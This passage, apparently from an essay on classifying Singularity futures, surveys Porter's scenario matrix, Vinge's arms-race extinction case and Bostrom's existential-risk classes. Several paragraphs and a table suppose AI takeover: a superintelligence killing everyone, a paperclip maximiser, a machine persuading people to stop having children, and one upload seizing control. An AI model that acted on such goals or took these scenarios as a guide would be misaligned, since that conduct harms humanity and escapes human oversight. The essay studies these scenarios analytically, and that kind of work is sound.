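Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, proposed a way to sort scenarios without relying on a definition. He suggested collecting all of them, including those in which no Singularity happens, and identifying the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes an axis of a "scenario matrix", so each cell is one possible set of answers. Every known scenario has a cell, and an empty cell represents a kind of future that nobody has yet worked out.

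Vinge found Porter's matrix attractive, though he noted that scenario planners often do better with three or four scenarios. The matrix quickly becomes too large to explore. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells, and twenty give more than a million. Vinge thought a science-fiction writer would find stories in almost every cell.

The matrix can separate malignant futures from benign ones if it includes the right questions, but it doesn't show which futures are likely. Porter joked about this at the end of the symposium, telling the list that he had written down the possibilities and flipped a coin to discover what would happen at the Singularity. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not raise them to its own level, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

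Vinge was willing to give odds, though he called betting on the subject "really foolish". On 15 September 1998 he ranked these futures from most to least likely, with the last two tied:

1. A very hard takeoff begins in a network of many small, distributed processes.
2. No Singularity happens, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software.
3. People amplify their own intelligence.
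4. People and their machines gradually come to form a single superhuman entity, which Vinge called "Metaman".

Vinge, who had made the term "Singularity" famous, surprisingly put "no Singularity" second on his list. His reason was what he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the possibility that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount. Large projects would keep collapsing under their own complexity.

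He did not claim that this was true, and admitted he had not said how to measure effectiveness. He would bet on failure if engineers went on writing deterministic programs, but would take a turn to less predictable methods modelled on biology as a sign that the Singularity was probably coming. Neural networks, which learn from examples and often surprise the people who train them, are much closer to those methods than to deterministic programs.

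Vinge did not rank futures by whether people survive them. A hard takeoff could leave everyone immortal or dead, and if software engineering failed, people would face nuclear weapons without superhuman help. When Vinge named a likely cause of extinction, it was a political situation rather than one of his four routes. He agreed with Sandberg that even a large disaster would probably do little to slow technical progress in the long run. He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments.

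In Vinge's example, two countries each have a military programme to build a superhuman intellect, and each is convinced that whoever finishes first will win forever. They spy on each other with better and better technology. The race speeds up until only hours remain, and people take very big risks. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

He didn't explain the mechanism, but it could work as follows. If each side needs a month to test its machine and believes the other is a week from finishing, each expects to lose if it tests. Both therefore skip testing, although both would be safer if they both tested. The resulting superhuman machine might kill everyone and survive. Vinge called such an event an extinction, though Moravec might have called the machine an heir.

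Vinge was a novelist, and his account of spies and final hours would suit a novel. Bostrom later warned that people may find a future plausible because it resembles familiar films and books. Few films show humanity dying out without warning and with nothing to replace it, because there would be no heroes to follow. People might therefore underestimate the likelihood of dull disasters and overestimate that of dramatic ones, though an arms race can be both dramatic and likely.

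In 2000 Broderick arranged the possible futures as a tree whose branches follow the routes technology might take. He covered who survives in a list at the end. The tree is useful for deciding which laboratories to watch but less helpful for deciding which futures to prevent, because the same technology could be used whether everyone uploads voluntarily or someone forces them to.

### Bostrom's existential risks

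Bostrom classified risks by the scope and intensity of their harm, and treated probability separately. The scope can be personal, local or global, and the intensity can be endurable or terminal.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | A thinner ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom uses "terminal" for some outcomes that kill no one. He counts a life sentence as terminal for the prisoner, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people, because the victims lose most of their potential to live the kind of life they want. He likewise defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

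He divided existential disasters into four classes and named them partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Superintelligence or uploading can play a part in all of them.

| Class | What happens | Example with superintelligence or uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal kills everyone |
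| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A machine of limited ability holds humanity back forever |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow form | One upload makes itself superhuman and rules by its own preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Fast-copying minds outcompete those that spend anything on hobbies |

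Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. A shutdown would be an unusual kind of extinction because, if Moravec was right that people are living in a replay of history, everyone could vanish in an instant while the minds running the replay would only stop remembering it.

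In his main example of a shriek, one upload improves its own mind so quickly that it becomes superhuman while everyone else is still at roughly human level. It can then stop anyone else from uploading, and the future depends on the preferences of a single egoist.

If the pattern view is correct, a human person survives in this example, fully conscious and with all of her memories. The outcome is still a disaster because the world contains so little of the good that was possible. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can identify shrieks without first deciding what is desirable, but he thought some scenarios would count as shrieks on most reasonable views.

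His whimpers raise the same problem. He thought that even if secure property rights kept the minds with hobbies from dying out, their shrinking share of everything might still count as a whimper if enough potential was lost. He measured that loss against the best that might have happened, not against the present.

### What the definition protects

The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of greatly enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become". If everyone became posthuman and the new civilisation achieved a good part of what was possible, there would have been no existential disaster by this definition, even though no unmodified humans remained.

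A future could also count as a crunch even if biological humans lived on, reasonably happy, for as long as the Earth remained habitable. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that permanently stops progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are content. Another is "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world turns out to be too difficult. Vinge had called a similar future, in which progress levels off without superhuman minds, a golden age, but he also imagined its people looking back on the present as the "era of failed dreams".

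Technological arrest does not fit the definition very well. If nobody could ever have built a posthuman world, humanity never had the potential to build one and so has not lost it. The example fits only if humanity could have overcome the obstacle but didn't.

Bostrom noticed that the definition could also leave out people alive today, many of whom want to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition would be a shriek if it took eighty years, because nearly all of them would be dead by then unless life extension or cryonics worked. At the rate he gave, 150,000 deaths a day, about 4.4 billion people would die during the delay. He said that whether this counts as a shriek depends on a profound problem about value, which he did not try to solve.

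Someone who cares about present people has a reason to hurry towards a posthuman world and accept some danger, but someone who cares only about the potential of intelligent life can wait, since eighty years is a tiny part of a future that might last millions. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster, and it favours waiting. Under that rule, a transition that billions of people do not live to see is as acceptable as one that everyone survives, unless their absence makes the outcome a shriek.

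The definition doesn't mention consent either. Bostrom discusses the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children. He writes that a collective decision to die out would be an existential disaster if it was mistaken, but not if it really were better not to exist, so the classification doesn't depend on whether everyone agreed.

A superintelligence that kills everyone is hard to classify. Bostrom lists it as a bang, the class in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct, but the machine itself comes from Earth and is intelligent. He says in a note that a superintelligence that held humanity back would cause a shriek if it was advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity. By the same reasoning, the machine that turned the solar system into a calculating device might be a very narrow posthuman civilisation with one member.

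Readers raised this objection in a forum thread on a draft of Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity* (December 2011). One pointed out that unfriendly AIs are also Earth-originating intelligent life. Someone replied that they would be intelligent but wondered whether they would be alive. One suggestion was to define life as whatever persists by copying. By that definition, grey goo would be alive but a single calculating device that never copied itself would not.

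The second half of the definition makes this problem less serious. A machine that calculates forever uses up the potential of intelligent life, so the outcome is an existential disaster whether or not the machine is alive. But the classification then depends entirely on what counts as good potential, and the word "annihilate" has no bearing on it.

In the version he published in 2013, Bostrom made the value judgement explicit by writing of "premature" extinction and of potential for "desirable" development. He also replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A crunch had meant failing to become posthuman, whereas stagnation meant failing to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. Unmodified humans who mastered every useful technology would therefore avoid stagnation.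 But he still did not require *Homo sapiens* to survive, which troubles critics such as Émile Torres.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper defines the term in more than one way. For instance, Bostrom says that an existential risk imperils humankind as a whole. A reader who takes "humankind" to mean the human species will count a takeover by wise and happy machines as such a risk, though it need not be one under the main definition.

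### Eight scenarios in one table

Nobody at the symposium filled in Porter's matrix. The table below is a modern reconstruction. Its six questions come from the arguments of the period and later replies to them. It covers seven scenarios without biological humans and, for comparison, technological arrest.

| Scenario | Biological humans | Continuing persons | Human information | Conscious successors | Shared values | Consent |
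|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine turns everything into paperclips | No | No | Only while useful | Unknown | No | No |
| Robots inherit the Earth after people fade away | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful | To each robot, not to the ending |
| A machine persuades everyone to have no children | No | No | Perhaps | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Everyone uploads by choice | No | If the pattern view is true | Yes | If uploads are conscious | Yes, at first | Yes |
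| Someone forces everyone to upload | No | If the pattern view is true | Yes | If uploads are conscious | Yes, at first | No |
| Great minds replay human history | No | Disputed | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Uploads outsource all their thinking | No | No | In part | No | No | To each purchase, not to the ending |
| Technological arrest | Yes | No, people die as they do now | Yes | Yes | Largely | Usually nobody decides |

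The criteria differ least on the paperclip maker. It might keep some records of humanity while they were useful, but hardly anyone would think this made the outcome benign. Whether the machine is conscious, which is listed as unknown, could matter more. If it was conscious and enjoyed every paperclip, someone who cared only about total pleasure would have to count that enjoyment in the future's favour, but it would not change the view of someone who wanted successors to share human values.

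Whether it is better for robots to inherit the Earth or for humans to survive without ever progressing depends on the criterion. A person who wants the species to survive will prefer technological arrest. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, arrest is a disaster, while the robusers' inheritance might be a success if the robots achieve what is desirable. Moravec would also have preferred the robots, but because he saw them as humanity's children, a criterion the table does not include. Neither scenario preserves anyone now alive, so a person who mainly wanted to avoid dying would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

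The two uploading scenarios differ only in whether people consented. Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster does not depend on consent, so forced uploading that led to a flourishing posthuman civilisation would not be one. He could still call it a monstrous crime, because avoiding existential disaster is a very low standard.

If a superintelligence persuades people to stop having children, the outcome passes the test of consent, although eventually no one is left alive. A strict equivalence theorist would find nothing wrong with it. Under Bostrom's definition, the classification depends on whether people were right to stop and on what the machine does afterwards. If it builds a wonderful civilisation, the potential of intelligent life may survive intact. How much the consent should count is also uncertain, because a superintelligence might be able to persuade people of almost anything.

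Replayed history does well when judged by how much human information survives, and it might even bring back the dead, but the people in it have no control over their lives. The outsourced uploads had more control, since each of them agreed to every purchase. Their world may still contain a great deal of human knowledge, but no one is left in it. Bostrom would call this outcome a whimper, while someone who cared only about preserving information would struggle to explain what had gone wrong.

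Counting the favourable answers would not settle these disagreements. Technological arrest would score well, though Bostrom considered it a disaster, and a library would count as much as a population. Someone has to decide how much each column matters, and the period's classifications left people free to disagree about that.

The table also lacks some questions that would change the verdict. For example, someone could force everyone to upload and then either give them good lives or torture them forever. Both futures have the same six answers, so they occupy the same cell. Porter's method would separate them by adding an axis for welfare, which would double the size of the matrix if the answer was yes or no.

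In 1998, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that might exterminate humanity because doing so was truly right. Classifying this scenario would require another axis, because every column could contain a "no" and Yudkowsky would still have called the outcome good at the time.
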